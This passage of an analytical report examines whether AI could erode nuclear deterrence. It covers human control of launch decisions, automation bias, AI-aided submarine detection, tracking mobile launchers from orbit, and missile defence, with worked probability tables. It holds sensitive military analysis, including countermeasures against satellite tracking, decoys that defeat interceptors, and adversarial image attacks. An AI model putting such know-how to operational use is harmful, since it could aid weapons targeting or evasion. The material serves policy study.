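Many of these dangers depend on armed forces adopting unreliable systems. Horowitz points out that they have strong reasons not to. They test equipment extensively, they want to control their most destructive weapons, and leaders generally dislike having their choices made for them. When the United States was developing its B-21 bomber, the general in charge of its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles said he wanted a crew on board, particularly for nuclear missions. Well-designed software could also prevent some of the mistakes that human operators make when they are tired, angry or badly trained.

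There are exceptions, and Horowitz expects more of them among states that fear they could not retaliate after a nuclear attack. Russia has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, although outsiders disagree about how far development has progressed.

People also disagree about how much the Cold War record should reassure us. If governments avoided accidental nuclear war mainly through luck, making warning systems more complex is a serious risk. If they avoided it through planning and well-trained people, they may be able to manage AI in the same way. The 1983 incident fits either explanation, because Petrov was an experienced officer who reasoned well, but he was on duty partly by luck.

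According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear states have made some form of commitment to keep people in control, with Israel and North Korea the exceptions. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control that decision. The agreement was an important statement from two rivals, but it was not a treaty and included no means of checking compliance.

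Congress included a statement of policy in the annual defence act that became law in December 2024 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The policy covers the execution of an order more clearly than the warnings and advice that come before it.

The UN General Assembly backed a resolution on the subject by large majorities in late 2025, first in committee and then in full session. It urges nuclear states to keep human control over command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia voted against it, though both accept the general principle. The resolution is not legally binding, so its main effect is to show how much other countries support the idea.

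Schwartz and Horowitz would like nuclear states to go further and sign a binding ban on automated launch, backed by domestic law. They concede that checking compliance would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Inspectors can count missiles, but a government could change its software after they left. A treaty would still make breaking the promise more politically damaging. It would do less about software that advises people, which the ban would still allow.

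### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

Suppose that software classifies a warning as genuine, predicts that the enemy will fire again and gives a president three options, all of them military. Every promise about human control would be kept, because the president could reject all three, but there would be only a few minutes to find out what the software left out.

Adding people helps only if they can judge the evidence separately. Two officers who each miss one false alarm in ten would both miss only one in 100 if their errors were independent. But if both read the same summary, and the software has left out the clue that would expose the mistake, the chance that both miss the false alarm could return to one in ten. An arsenal whose weapons all depend on one network has the same problem.

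This makes the delegation tipping point hard to date. Officials could reach it through a series of reasonable steps that each saved time or staff, possibly well before the mid-2030s. But it is not inevitable, because governments can choose how they use the software and can stop using it.

Some designs make human control more meaningful. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that automation bias falls most when a system encourages people to question its results and check them independently. Explanations alone can make the bias worse if they are too simple or too hard to follow. In a warning centre, officers could record their own judgement before seeing the software's, or one team could work directly from the sensor readings. Either would take time and trained staff, which governments hope AI will save.

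## Whether AI can find missile submarines

A single surviving missile submarine could make a disarming strike fail, so Pimpale's dispute with Winter-Levy and Lalwani depends partly on how much AI could help a navy find submerged submarines.

### What sonar hears

Radar finds aircraft because radio waves pass easily through air. Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radar waves almost at the surface. Light travels further but fades within a few hundred metres, even in clear water. Sound can travel for hundreds of miles, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening.

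Passive sonar uses underwater microphones and makes no sound of its own. It picks up noise from a submarine's pumps, turbines and propeller, and from water flowing past the hull. Machinery running at a constant speed produces steady tones, which stand out from the noise of the sea. In 2018, near the Senkaku Islands, Japan's navy detected the tones of a Chinese attack submarine, a nuclear-powered boat that hunts ships and other submarines. *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, a commentary by Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the incident and compares the boat to a Soviet design from the 1970s.

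Newer submarines are much quieter because designers isolate the machinery from the hull. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that nuclear submarines occasionally collide because they can't hear each other. A British and a French missile submarine did so in the Atlantic in 2009. Rising background noise in the sea is also making submarines harder to hear, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) calculates that climate change is shortening acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas it covers.

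A navy can instead use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and listens for echoes. This works against a silent boat, but the boat can usually hear the pulses from much further away than the searcher can detect the echo, so the crew has time to move away.

### What AI adds to sonar

Software can pick out fainter sounds and sort through many more of them. Kaushal argues in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that sorting is the main difficulty, because navies have enough good sensors but these produce more and messier data than people can manage.

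If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its power falls with the square of the distance, so software that could recognise a signal a quarter as strong would double a sonar's range. A rival could cancel this gain by making its submarines four times quieter. Stefanick expects quieter designs to reduce detection range more than better signal processing extends it. He adds that quietening eventually stops being worthwhile because the boat is already so hard to hear. At that point, doubling the detection range might only extend it from one mile to two.

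AI could help more with false alarms. A sonar system has to classify each sound as a submarine or noise, and searching a large area can involve millions of these classifications an hour. Suppose a network makes a million an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in every 100,000, producing ten false alarms an hour. If an aircraft needs two hours to check each one, 20 aircraft have to be in the air all the time. Software that cut false alarms to one an hour, without missing more submarines, would reduce this to two aircraft.

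To do this, the software needs good examples. A navy can record its own submarines as often as it likes, but it may have few recordings of a rival's newest boats moving slowly on patrol.

Sanchez examined AI alongside quantum sensors, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and that the improvement would be gradual.

### Magnets, lasers, satellites and drones

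A missile submarine is about 170 metres long and made of steel, so it slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Quantum magnetometers use the behaviour of atoms to measure very small magnetic fields, but the distortion weakens with roughly the cube of the distance. To detect a submarine from ten times as far away, a sensor would have to be about 1,000 times more sensitive. If today's range were 500 metres, that improvement would extend it to only 5 kilometres. A more sensitive instrument also picks up more natural variation from rocks, waves and solar activity, so at some point extra sensitivity stops helping.

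Lasers could in principle search from above, using blue-green light, which penetrates seawater best. Researchers in Qingdao want to build a satellite laser that can find submarines as deep as 500 metres. Even in water so clear that the beam loses only half its strength every 25 metres, light returns from a submarine at 100 metres with 1/256 of its strength after the 200-metre round trip. From 500 metres, it returns with about a trillionth, before allowing for clouds and for light that scatters away from the sensor. Lasers may therefore threaten a shallow submarine, but a crew can avoid much of the danger by diving.

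Satellite radar can't see into the water, but it can look for the faint patterns that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Stefanick accepts that radar can sometimes detect these, but found no evidence that it can do so reliably when a missile submarine is deep and slow, as it normally is on patrol. Wind, waves and currents make surface patterns too. A satellite also has to return often, because in two hours a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within about 1,080 square kilometres.

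Underwater drones avoid these problems by getting close. Horowitz (2026), in testimony to a US commission on China, describes a Chinese prototype called the Haishen 6000, which is 25 feet long, carries several kinds of sonar and can dive to 6,000 metres. But endurance matters more than depth for this task. The power a vehicle needs to move through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a drone whose battery lasted 30 days at 2.5 knots would last less than four days at 5 knots. A nuclear submarine can keep going for months.

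Several drones could take turns trailing a submarine, but they would have to communicate, and their signals could give them away. Stefanick therefore thinks drones are unlikely to trail missile submarines reliably in the next decade or two. They are better suited to waiting in a narrow strait, where they don't have to keep up with a submarine.

### A boat lost for a day

Suppose a navy loses track of a submarine moving at 5 knots. After 24 hours, the submarine could be anywhere within 120 nautical miles of its last known position. That circle covers about 155,000 square kilometres, slightly more than England and Wales together.

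Now suppose a hunter arrives, moving at 10 knots and detecting anything within 5 nautical miles on either side. It sweeps 100 square nautical miles an hour. Its chance of success in any hour is roughly the area it sweeps divided by the area the submarine could be in. But the circle keeps growing with the square of the time since the last contact, so each hour of searching is worth less than the one before. If the hunter searches at random and never gives up, its total chance of finding the submarine is:

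chance = 1 − e^(−*S* ÷ (π × *u*² × *T*))

*S* is the area swept per hour, *u* is the submarine's speed, and *T* is the number of hours between the last contact and the start of the search.

| Hours since last contact | Area the submarine could be in | Chance that one hunter ever finds it | Chance with ten hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 km² | 72% | Over 99% |
| 6 | 9,700 km² | 19% | 88% |
| 24 | 155,000 km² | 5% | 41% |
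| 72 | 1,400,000 km² | 2% | 16% |

If AI doubled the hunter's detection range, its chance of finding the submarine after a 24-hour delay would rise from 5% to 10%. Arriving after six hours with the old sonar would raise it to 19%. A faster response therefore helps more than a large increase in detection range, and AI might provide both by recognising contacts sooner and directing hunters to them. With the old sonar and a day's delay, it would take 57 hunters to raise the chance to 95%. That is unrealistic for crewed submarines but might be possible for cheap drones if they had the necessary range and sensors.

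The formula assumes that the submarine is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle and can keep moving outwards. In practice, coasts and patrol boundaries eventually stop the circle from growing. One hunter would need about 19 days to search a fixed area of 155,000 square kilometres once. The submarine might move into water the hunter had already searched, so Stefanick calculates that a 95% chance of finding it takes about three times as long. That would be about eight weeks here.

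How easily a missile submarine can be found therefore depends heavily on where it patrols. Cote (2019) writes that "to some degree, undersea geography is destiny." American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese ones mostly stay in smaller seas near home, where a patient hunter would have a better chance of finding them.

An attack submarine hunting there is also in danger, because the defender can search for it with seabed sensors, ships and aircraft. If the attack submarine has a 2% chance each day of finding its target, and the defender's sensors have a 6% chance of finding the attack submarine, the odds are 6 to 2 that the defender succeeds first, a 75% chance. Doubling the number of sensors would raise this to about 86%. A missile submarine can also deliberately pass over its own side's sensors to expose any submarine following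 it, which Cold War analysts called "delousing".

### Detecting one boat and destroying a fleet

Detecting a submarine means deciding that one is present, and tracking it means knowing where it is from then on. A disarming strike requires both, and a weapon must also reach the submarine before it fires its missiles.

Tracking a submarine with passive sonar is difficult because the sonar usually gives only the direction of a sound. To find the distance, the hunter has to listen from several positions, so it needs to move without being heard. American submarines could do this in the Cold War because they were much quieter than Soviet ones, but Stefanick thinks they are very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China.

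A network of sensors could track a submarine by joining a series of contacts into a path. But false alarms can also form a believable path, and the tracking software may then follow a submarine that doesn't exist. Above a certain density of false alarms, which differs between systems, the software can lose its target even with unlimited computing power. Better AI would not remove this limit, although better sensors might keep false alarms below it.

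Suppose eight missile submarines are at sea, and an attacker has a 90% chance of detecting each one, the same chance of tracking it until the attack, and the same chance of then destroying it in time. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 73% chance of destroying any given submarine but only an 8% chance of destroying all eight. The attacker's odds improve as the fleet gets smaller, so Britain and France, with four missile submarines each, are more vulnerable.

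The attacker also needs enough attack submarines to follow the missile submarines. The United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022. If keeping one on station requires three in the fleet, following eight missile submarines would occupy 24 of those 50 during a crisis, when they would also be needed elsewhere. Hudson Institute's *Sustaining the Undersea Advantage* warns that current American methods work when enemy submarines go to sea infrequently but would probably break down if many went at once. A country that feared a disarming strike would have good reason to send many to sea.

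### The Chinese claim of a 5% escape chance

In August 2025 engineers at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, led by Meng Hao, published a study of an AI system for hunting submarines. The system combines readings from radar, underwater sensors and helicopter-dropped sonar buoys with measurements of the water's temperature and saltiness. It then advises the crew where to search and how to respond when a submarine zigzags or releases decoys.

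Journalists reported the main result differently. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%* says only one submarine in 20 would escape detection and attack. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) says the system located its target in about 95% of computer simulations. heise online's *Only 5 percent chance of escape* reports a similar figure for locating and tracking, but says the submarine's chance of survival falls to 5% once the AI has found it.

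If heise online is right about the 5%, the figure covers only submarines that the helicopters have already found, and leaves out most of the problem, which is finding them. Suppose the helicopters have a one-in-ten chance of finding a submarine and a 95% chance of destroying it once they do. The submarine's overall chance of survival is still about 90%.

DW reports that the system finds its target in 95% of cases, but that result depends on where the search begins and which sensors are already in place. Black and Kaushal's RUSI commentary says the simulation relied on several linked layers of active and passive sensors. The system would presumably also need detailed knowledge of how the target sounds. Black and Kaushal conclude that it would work mainly in narrow straits or waters China already controls, and that the reports don't show that China has built and tested the necessary network.

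Other Chinese research shows how much these assumptions matter. Liu and Nian (2025), *On Influencing Factors of Anti-submarine Effectiveness of Sonar Buoys*, in the same journal, start their model with earlier information about where the submarine might be. That is reasonable for studying a helicopter mission, but it means part of the search has already been done. A different simulation, *Probabilistic perception-based TS-DQN decision-making for autonomous USV submarine search*, used AI to steer an uncrewed surface vessel and found the submarine in only 38.85% of trials, even though this was 18 times better than the next-best algorithm.

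The Chinese work is more worrying for attack submarines that have to operate near China, for example in a war over Taiwan. Asia Times describes a planned five-layer Chinese network that includes satellites, uncrewed boats, underwater gliders and seabed sensors. It could make the South China Sea very dangerous for American submarines and so protect the Chinese missile submarines that patrol there. It would do little against American missile submarines in the open Pacific. Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that a fully networked AI system was an interesting goal but currently seemed optimistic.

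### How the main assessments reached their conclusions

*Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), from the Australian National University, is the most pessimistic of the detailed studies. It concluded that the oceans are likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. In a later article for The Conversation, the researchers put "likely" at 75% and "very likely" at 90%. The study also found that progress in hiding submarines would only lower the chance of detection from "very likely" to "likely".

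These numbers come from expert judgement. The researchers held a two-day workshop in 2019 to identify developments that might matter, such as better batteries, underwater communication and new sensors. They gave each outcome a starting probability of 50%. Next they judged how strongly progress in one area would affect another, and gave each link a probability of 75% or 90%. Finally, they added opinions from a sample of published papers, weighted by reliability, and combined everything with software called Intelfuze.

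This method makes the reasoning visible, and other experts can replace any judgement they disagree with. But the results of 75% and 90% reflect the experts' estimates, not measurements of how far away a sensor can detect a submarine. Bradbury and colleagues call their analysis "a series of educated guesses". The results also depend on how the model combines these estimates. It treats each advance as an influence that makes transparency more likely. If a worldwide sensor network instead needed five separate advances, each with an independent 75% chance of happening by the 2050s, the chance of getting all five would be only 24%. That figure is probably too low, since better computing would help with several of the advances.

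Their definition of "transparent" requires only that sensors can measure the ocean in enough detail to detect large objects such as submarines. For a disarming strike, an attacker would also have to identify and follow every boat.

Stefanick uses the physics of sensors and the mathematics of search and tracking to explain why missile submarines are hard to detect. He argues that new technology is more likely to protect them than to threaten them, because sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than in distant waters. His argument also depends on a political and industrial assumption that the United States and its allies will improve their sensors at about the same pace as China and Russia. If one state gets far ahead, as in Pimpale's scenario, the defender might lose some of its advantage near home.

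Sanchez goes through the proposed technologies one by one. This is the most direct way to test claims about the next decade, because engineers already know roughly what each kind of sensor can do. It is less reliable for the 2050s, when somebody may have discovered a method not on the list. Stefanick's forecast has the same weakness, so the two are not fully independent evidence about the distant future.

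The sharpest disagreement about the next ten years comes from David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London. He argues that AI is already making the ocean transparent to machines, and Asia Times reports that he thinks it could be transparent by the mid-2030s. He expects AI to combine data from many sources, work without tiring and learn to predict where submarines will go, all of which is plausible. He compares this to the arrival of radar, but radar revealed aircraft because radio waves travel so well through air. Although AI can combine many weak signals from the sea, no known signal passes through water as easily as radio does through air.

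The physical evidence favours Stefanick and Sanchez for the period to about 2036, especially for submarines in the open ocean. The Australian study does not contradict them, because its forecast is for the 2050s. Its warning matters more to governments now building submarines they expect to use for decades.

### What result would change the assessment

The strongest evidence against this view would be a trial in which a network followed a quiet missile submarine in the open ocean for several weeks while the crew tried to escape. The navy would need to report how many false alarms the network produced and repeat the trial in different seasons and with several submarines at once. A single detection, or a high success rate in a simulation that starts near the target, would not be enough.

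A breakthrough in satellite radar would also help hunters. If satellites could reliably detect a deep, slow submarine every hour, the search area would shrink from 155,000 square kilometres to about 270, and aircraft or drones might then have a realistic chance of tracking it. Doubling the range of passive sonar would help much less, because hunters would still have to search a very large area whenever they lost contact.

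A navy that achieved either result would probably keep it secret, as the United States did with much of its tracking of Soviet submarines, so the lack of a successful public trial is only weak evidence that no navy has done so. The physical limits on sound, light and magnetic fields are stronger evidence, because they apply to secret programmes too.

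## Whether AI can find mobile launchers and make missile defence work

Mobile launchers are easier to look for than submarines, because light and radar waves travel much further through air than through seawater. A launcher for a long-range missile is a truck roughly 20 metres long, and commercial satellites can pick out objects less than a metre across. But its crew can move, hide or disguise it, and an attacker has to hit it as well as find it. Missile defence becomes important to the attacker if some launchers, or a submarine, survive to fire.

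### Looking for a truck from orbit

Optical satellites need daylight and clear skies, which they get over land only about 30% of the time, according to Fetter and Sankaran (2024) in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. They checked a year of hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that a satellite could have photographed all four at once in only 64 of 8,760 hours. An attacker planning a surprise strike could wait for such an hour, but an attacker in a crisis might not be able to.

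Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes a satellite collects along its path to produce an image as sharp as a much larger antenna would give. Ground moving target indication detects moving objects by the slight change in frequency of the radar pulses they reflect. This is hard to do from space because the satellite itself travels at about 7.5 kilometres a second, more than 500 times as fast as a truck doing 50 km/h. The radar has to separate the truck's tiny frequency shift from the huge one caused by the satellite's motion. If the truck stops, its shift disappears, and the satellite has to find it in an ordinary radar image.

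Pimpale estimates that existing radar satellites pass over a given region about every 30 minutes. Launcher crews who know the timetable can park in a shelter during each pass and drive between passes. More satellites would shorten the gaps until hiding this way became impractical.

Even if an attacker could track a mobile launcher continuously, the launcher could still move during the 20 to 40 minutes a long-range missile takes to arrive. Suppose it drives at 40 km/h and can go in any direction. If a satellite last located it 30 minutes before the attacker fired, and the missile takes another 30 minutes, the launcher could be anywhere within 40 kilometres, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. Continuous tracking up to the moment of firing would cut this to about 1,250 square kilometres, still far too large an area for one warhead.

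Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker would need several to a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen for one that could switch roads or drive off-road. At 12 warheads each, 100 launchers would take 1,200, more than three-quarters of the 1,550 that New START allowed the United States to deploy.

The alternative is to send the missile new directions in flight. American nuclear missiles can't receive them, because planners feared that an enemy might interfere with the signal. Their warheads also can't steer once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch. An attacker would therefore need a large new force of missiles as well as new satellites.

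### What the coverage studies assume

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is making hardening and concealment less effective. Lieber and Press's strongest numbers are for silos, which don't move. In the Belfer Center summary of their work, they write that plausible strikes could eliminate 200 hardened silos. At their figure of a 90% chance of success per warhead, firing two warheads at each silo would leave two silos intact on average, with only a 13% chance of destroying all 200. Firing three at each would raise that chance to 82% but require 600 warheads. These calculations assume that warheads fail independently and that the enemy doesn't launch on warning.

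They are more cautious about mobile forces. They call finding them "a major challenge" but think that hiding is becoming harder than ever.

Part of the disagreement is about cost. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on spending, studied radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. Fetter and Sankaran report that its most capable option had 21 satellites, which would have cost $33–46 billion to develop and build and about as much again to run for 20 years. Under the most optimistic assumptions, the satellites could observe fairly fast-moving vehicles 40% to 67% of the time. Even at 67%, the chance of seeing 20 moving launchers at once would be only about one in 3,000 if the gaps in coverage of each launcher were independent. Raising coverage of stationary objects to 75%, in images with one-metre detail, would have taken 88 satellites at roughly $1 billion each.

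Satellites have become much cheaper since the 2007 study, but the price of surveying a given area has fallen by roughly half at most. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5–10 million. Each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as one of the satellites in the study, so replacing one of those would take about 100 ICEYE satellites and cost $500 million to $1 billion. The larger gains are cheaper launches and more frequent passes, since the small satellites can be spread out.

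In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald simulated satellite constellations and attacks on two model adversaries, one about equal to the attacker and one weaker. He found that tracking launchers would take 50 or more radar satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat the system. Pimpale agrees that a state could build such a constellation today, even without an advantage in AI. They differ mainly over how long the countermeasures would protect the launchers.

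Launchers' survival also depends heavily on how crews operate them. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argued that existing studies implicitly assume that states operate their launchers badly. In his model, simple changes in how crews operate are enough to keep launchers survivable today. The model is qualitative, so it can't estimate how many launchers would survive a particular attack. It also assumes disciplined crews, which an army that rarely practises dispersal may lack.

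### The Scud hunt of 1991

The best-known attempt to destroy mobile missiles in wartime failed. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq used trucks in the desert to launch Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against the launchers and related sites, but a later survey commissioned by the US Air Force could not confirm that they had destroyed any mobile launchers. Iraqi crews used decoys, hid under bridges and drove away soon after firing.

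Lieber and Press acknowledge this failure but argue that the United States could now do much better. It has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, collects more kinds of signals and gets the results to commanders faster. These improvements address what went wrong in 1991, when aircraft often arrived after the launcher had gone.

In other ways, Iraq was an easier opponent than Russia or China would be. Allied pilots controlled the skies and had weeks to learn how the launcher crews behaved, and a launcher they missed could not destroy an American city. A nuclear attacker would have one advantage over those pilots, since a nuclear warhead doesn't have to land as close to its target as a conventional bomb. That could make up for an error of a few hundred metres in locating the launcher, but not for a launcher that has since driven 20 kilometres.

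### Sorting trucks from launchers

AI could help most with analysing the images. Software can search them for vehicles of the right shape, compare them with earlier pictures and send a short list to analysts. In 2017 the American military began using algorithms to find targets in drone footage through Project Maven, the forerunner of the Maven system described earlier. It has also funded research on using AI to spot preparations for missile launches in North Korea and elsewhere.

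The software has to be extremely accurate because launchers are rare. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 200,000 heavy trucks. Software that recognises every launcher but mistakes one truck in 1,000 for a launcher would report 300 launchers, of which 200 would be ordinary trucks. Cutting the error rate to one in 10,000 would leave 20 false reports.

An experimental US Air Force program shows how badly such software can fail in unfamiliar conditions. Its developers trained it on pictures of a single missile taken at a slant, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time, but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%. Image recognition has improved since that test in 2021, but developers still have few pictures of a rival's launchers hiding in wartime, and a president would see only the software's estimate of its accuracy.

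An enemy can also try to fool the software. Researchers have caused programs to misidentify objects by changing images in small ways that people can't notice. The same changes often fool other programs, so the enemy may not need a copy of the one it wants to deceive. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 proposed defences against such tricks. Fetter and Sankaran note that neither side can be sure of winning this contest, which is a larger problem for the attacker because a disarming strike has to work the first time.

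### Disguises, covers and attacks on satellites

A state can disguise its launchers as ordinary trucks instead of building decoys. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was developing a mobile missile carried in a vehicle that looked identical from the outside to a common articulated lorry. Hundreds of thousands of these lorries used Soviet roads. Even the sharpest satellite image would not have shown which ones carried missiles, so better software for analysing the images could not have found them. An attacker would need other clues, such as radio signals or a record of every vehicle that had left a missile base.

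Launcher crews can give off fewer radio signals by using landlines and very short transmissions. Generative AI could also produce false radio traffic that is hard to distinguish from real traffic. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each genuine one.

States could also hide launchers by covering roads with fine metal mesh and opaque fabric. The mesh blocks radar, as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves, and the fabric blocks cameras. The mesh would also block mobile phone and satellite navigation signals, so Pimpale expects states to cover a few hundred miles of remote government roads and leave public ones open. CSIS describes a North Korean missile base that already has a hardened drive-through shelter and what analysts believe is an underground facility.

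Pimpale adds that these protections could eventually defeat their own purpose. Confining a launcher to a known network of tunnels removes much of the uncertainty about its location that made it survivable, and the tunnels become targets. The defender would still gain time and force the attacker to use more warheads, but a long network would be expensive.

Jamming has a similar drawback, because a transmitter that floods a radar satellite with noise also reveals its own position. The defender would therefore need decoy jammers as well. In a war, the defender could attack the satellites themselves. Burdette (2025) describes the conventional wisdom that attackers have an overwhelming advantage in space. Fetter and Sankaran argue that large constellations of small satellites are much harder to disable, because the owner can lose many and launch replacements. The defender may only need a short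 gap in coverage to move its launchers, but attacking satellites during a crisis could itself start a war.

None of this settles the contest permanently. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) treats mobile missiles and the search for them as systems that evolve in response to each other. Lieber himself, quoted by Inside Science, expects North Korea to find countermeasures to whatever the United States develops.

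### What is in orbit in late 2026

The United States has already launched many of the satellites it would need for frequent coverage. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has put hundreds of small ones into orbit since 2024. *NRO Sends Third 2026 Architecture Mission Into Orbit With NROL-179 Launch* (Jamison, 2026) reports that they shorten the time between passes and help track moving ground targets. The office doesn't publish how often they pass or how reliably they can follow a vehicle.

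Reports conflict on when the satellites designed for this task will launch. In August 2025, Albon wrote in *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission* that the Space Force planned to launch the first within a year, whereas Pimpale gives 2028. The Space Force has since created its first operational unit for tracking moving targets from space, according to Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*. However, the launches it confirmed in September 2026 are for a separate programme to track aircraft, drones and cruise missiles.

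China has taken a different approach, with two satellites in geostationary orbit that stay above the same part of the Earth. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a radar satellite, Ludi Tance-4, and an optical one, Yaogan-41, which together watch large areas of ocean and coast. The radar's resolution is about 20 metres, so a missile launcher would appear as roughly one pixel. That may be enough to follow a large ship but not to tell a launcher from a lorry. China also has many satellites in lower orbits, but there is little public evidence that they can track moving vehicles. The ability to do so would matter more to Russia than to the United States, which has no mobile launchers.

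### Why missile defence matters more after a first strike

The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of stopping a warhead. They would stop about 24 warheads out of 400, so a country that struck first could not rely on such a defence against retaliation of that size.

If a first strike had already destroyed all but 11 of the 400, the defender could fire four of the same interceptors at each. As before, four shots give a 96% chance of stopping each warhead, so the chance of stopping all 11 is 0.96¹¹, or about 63%. The table shows how quickly this chance changes with the number of survivors.

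| Warheads that survive the first strike | Shots at each | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 11 | 4 | 0.5 | 63% |
| 22 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.7% |
| 44 | 1 | 20 | Almost zero |

Air University's *COTS and Space-Based Missile Defense* gives a slightly higher success rate of 58% and a required effectiveness of 97%, which also means four shots. These figures all assume that failures are independent and that the enemy uses no decoys.

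Decoys make the defence much less effective. If each of the 11 warheads arrives with three decoys that the defence can't recognise, the 44 interceptors face 44 objects and have one shot at each. About five warheads get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 11 falls from 63% to about 0.1%. Light decoys work well in space because there is no air to slow them down.

A rival that fears a first strike has to consider how many of its warheads would survive and then get past the interceptors. Assuming that only 11 would survive means assuming a very successful attack, since one missile submarine can carry many more.

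### Golden Dome and the physics of space interceptors

President Trump's Golden Dome programme is meant to defend the whole United States with ground-based interceptors, tracking satellites and interceptors in orbit. When Trump announced the design in May 2025, he put the cost at $175 billion and promised to finish the system before his term ends in January 2029.

The tracking satellites are the furthest along. In May 2026 the Space Force awarded SpaceX a $4.16 billion contract for a constellation to track aircraft and cruise missiles, and it wants the system operating by 2028, according to MeriTalk's *Space Force Awards $615M for Second Round of Aircraft-Tracking Satellite Contracts*. The officer in charge acknowledged in The Vanguard USA's *Space Force's first SB-AMTI launch* that the first satellites won't provide global coverage. Funding is also uncertain, as a Senate bill would provide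 $6 billion less for the programme than the Air Force wanted, according to Defense Daily's *SB-AMTI Gets $6 Billion Less in Senate Bill Than Envisioned by DAF*.

Interceptors in orbit have a harder task because they are meant to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it can release warheads and decoys. That phase lasts only three to five minutes, and an interceptor spends most of its orbit too far away to reach the missile in time.

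Suppose a missile burns for four minutes, the defence takes one minute to detect it and respond, and an interceptor averages 5 kilometres a second. The interceptor can then reach a missile up to 900 kilometres away. Keeping one interceptor within range of any launch site would take about 200, which is the Earth's surface area divided by the area of a circle of that radius. Firing four at each of ten missiles launched together from one area would require 8,000. If the enemy built missiles that burned for only three minutes, the range would fall to 600 kilometres and the total would rise to about 18,000. These are minimum figures, because real coverage would overlap.

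Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, also list burn time as a key factor in cost. They estimate that a constellation would need from several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The owner would also have to replace interceptors as they fell out of orbit. If each lasted five years, maintaining a constellation of 18,000 would take 3,600 new ones a year. Pimpale's price of $20 billion for 100,000 is far lower per interceptor because he expects AI-aided engineering and reusable rockets to cut costs.

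Space interceptors would work best against scattered mobile launchers that each carry a single missile, unless the crews coordinated to fire at the same time from one area. Fetter and Sankaran think this kind of defence might work against a small country such as North Korea, which has more than 200 launchers for shorter-range missiles, according to 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026). But they wrote in 2024 that nobody had proposed a workable version for missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China.

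Both countries are already developing weapons that could get past American defences. Hypersonic glide vehicles separate from their rockets and fly through the upper atmosphere at altitudes of 40 to 50 kilometres, while current American long-range interceptors can't engage anything below about 100 kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran think these weapons are probably meant mainly to evade missile defence, and consider them stabilising because they make retaliation more certain. China has also objected to much smaller defences. When the United States placed its THAAD system in South Korea, China protested that the system might help to distinguish Chinese warheads from decoys.

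### Where better software would help

AI can shorten the search for launchers by sorting images, matching them with radio signals and directing satellites to the places where launchers are most likely to be. It can't detect a launcher under an opaque roof or make a ballistic missile arrive sooner. A state that already had continuous radar coverage would gain more from missiles it could redirect in flight than from better image recognition.

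In missile defence, software might help most by recognising decoys. Suppose an attack consists of 11 warheads, each accompanied by three decoys. If the defence can't tell the decoys from the warheads, raising the interceptors' success rate from 55% to 80% would increase the chance of stopping every warhead from 0.1% to about 9%. Recognising every decoy would increase it to 63% even if the interceptors were no better, and doing both would increase it to 98%.

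To recognise decoys, however, the software needs data on how they appear to its sensors, and an enemy can keep its best ones secret until a war. In 1991 the Patriot system had trouble with Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight and produced debris its designers had not expected. Engineers had to make 11 software changes to get it to work, and they had time because the war lasted weeks. A defence against nuclear retaliation would have to cope with such surprises within minutes.

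Better software also can't make up for too few interceptors. If one submarine survived and fired 200 warheads, 44 interceptors with an 80% success rate would stop about 35 of them, even if the software recognised every decoy.

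## Whether the time left can be estimated

Published dates for when AI could upset nuclear deterrence range from about 2030 to the 2050s. This range overstates the disagreement, because the dates refer to different tipping points, and some began as the period that a workshop's organisers chose to discuss. A disarming strike would need advances in sensors, software and interceptors, which improve at different speeds, so its timing depends on the slowest of them.

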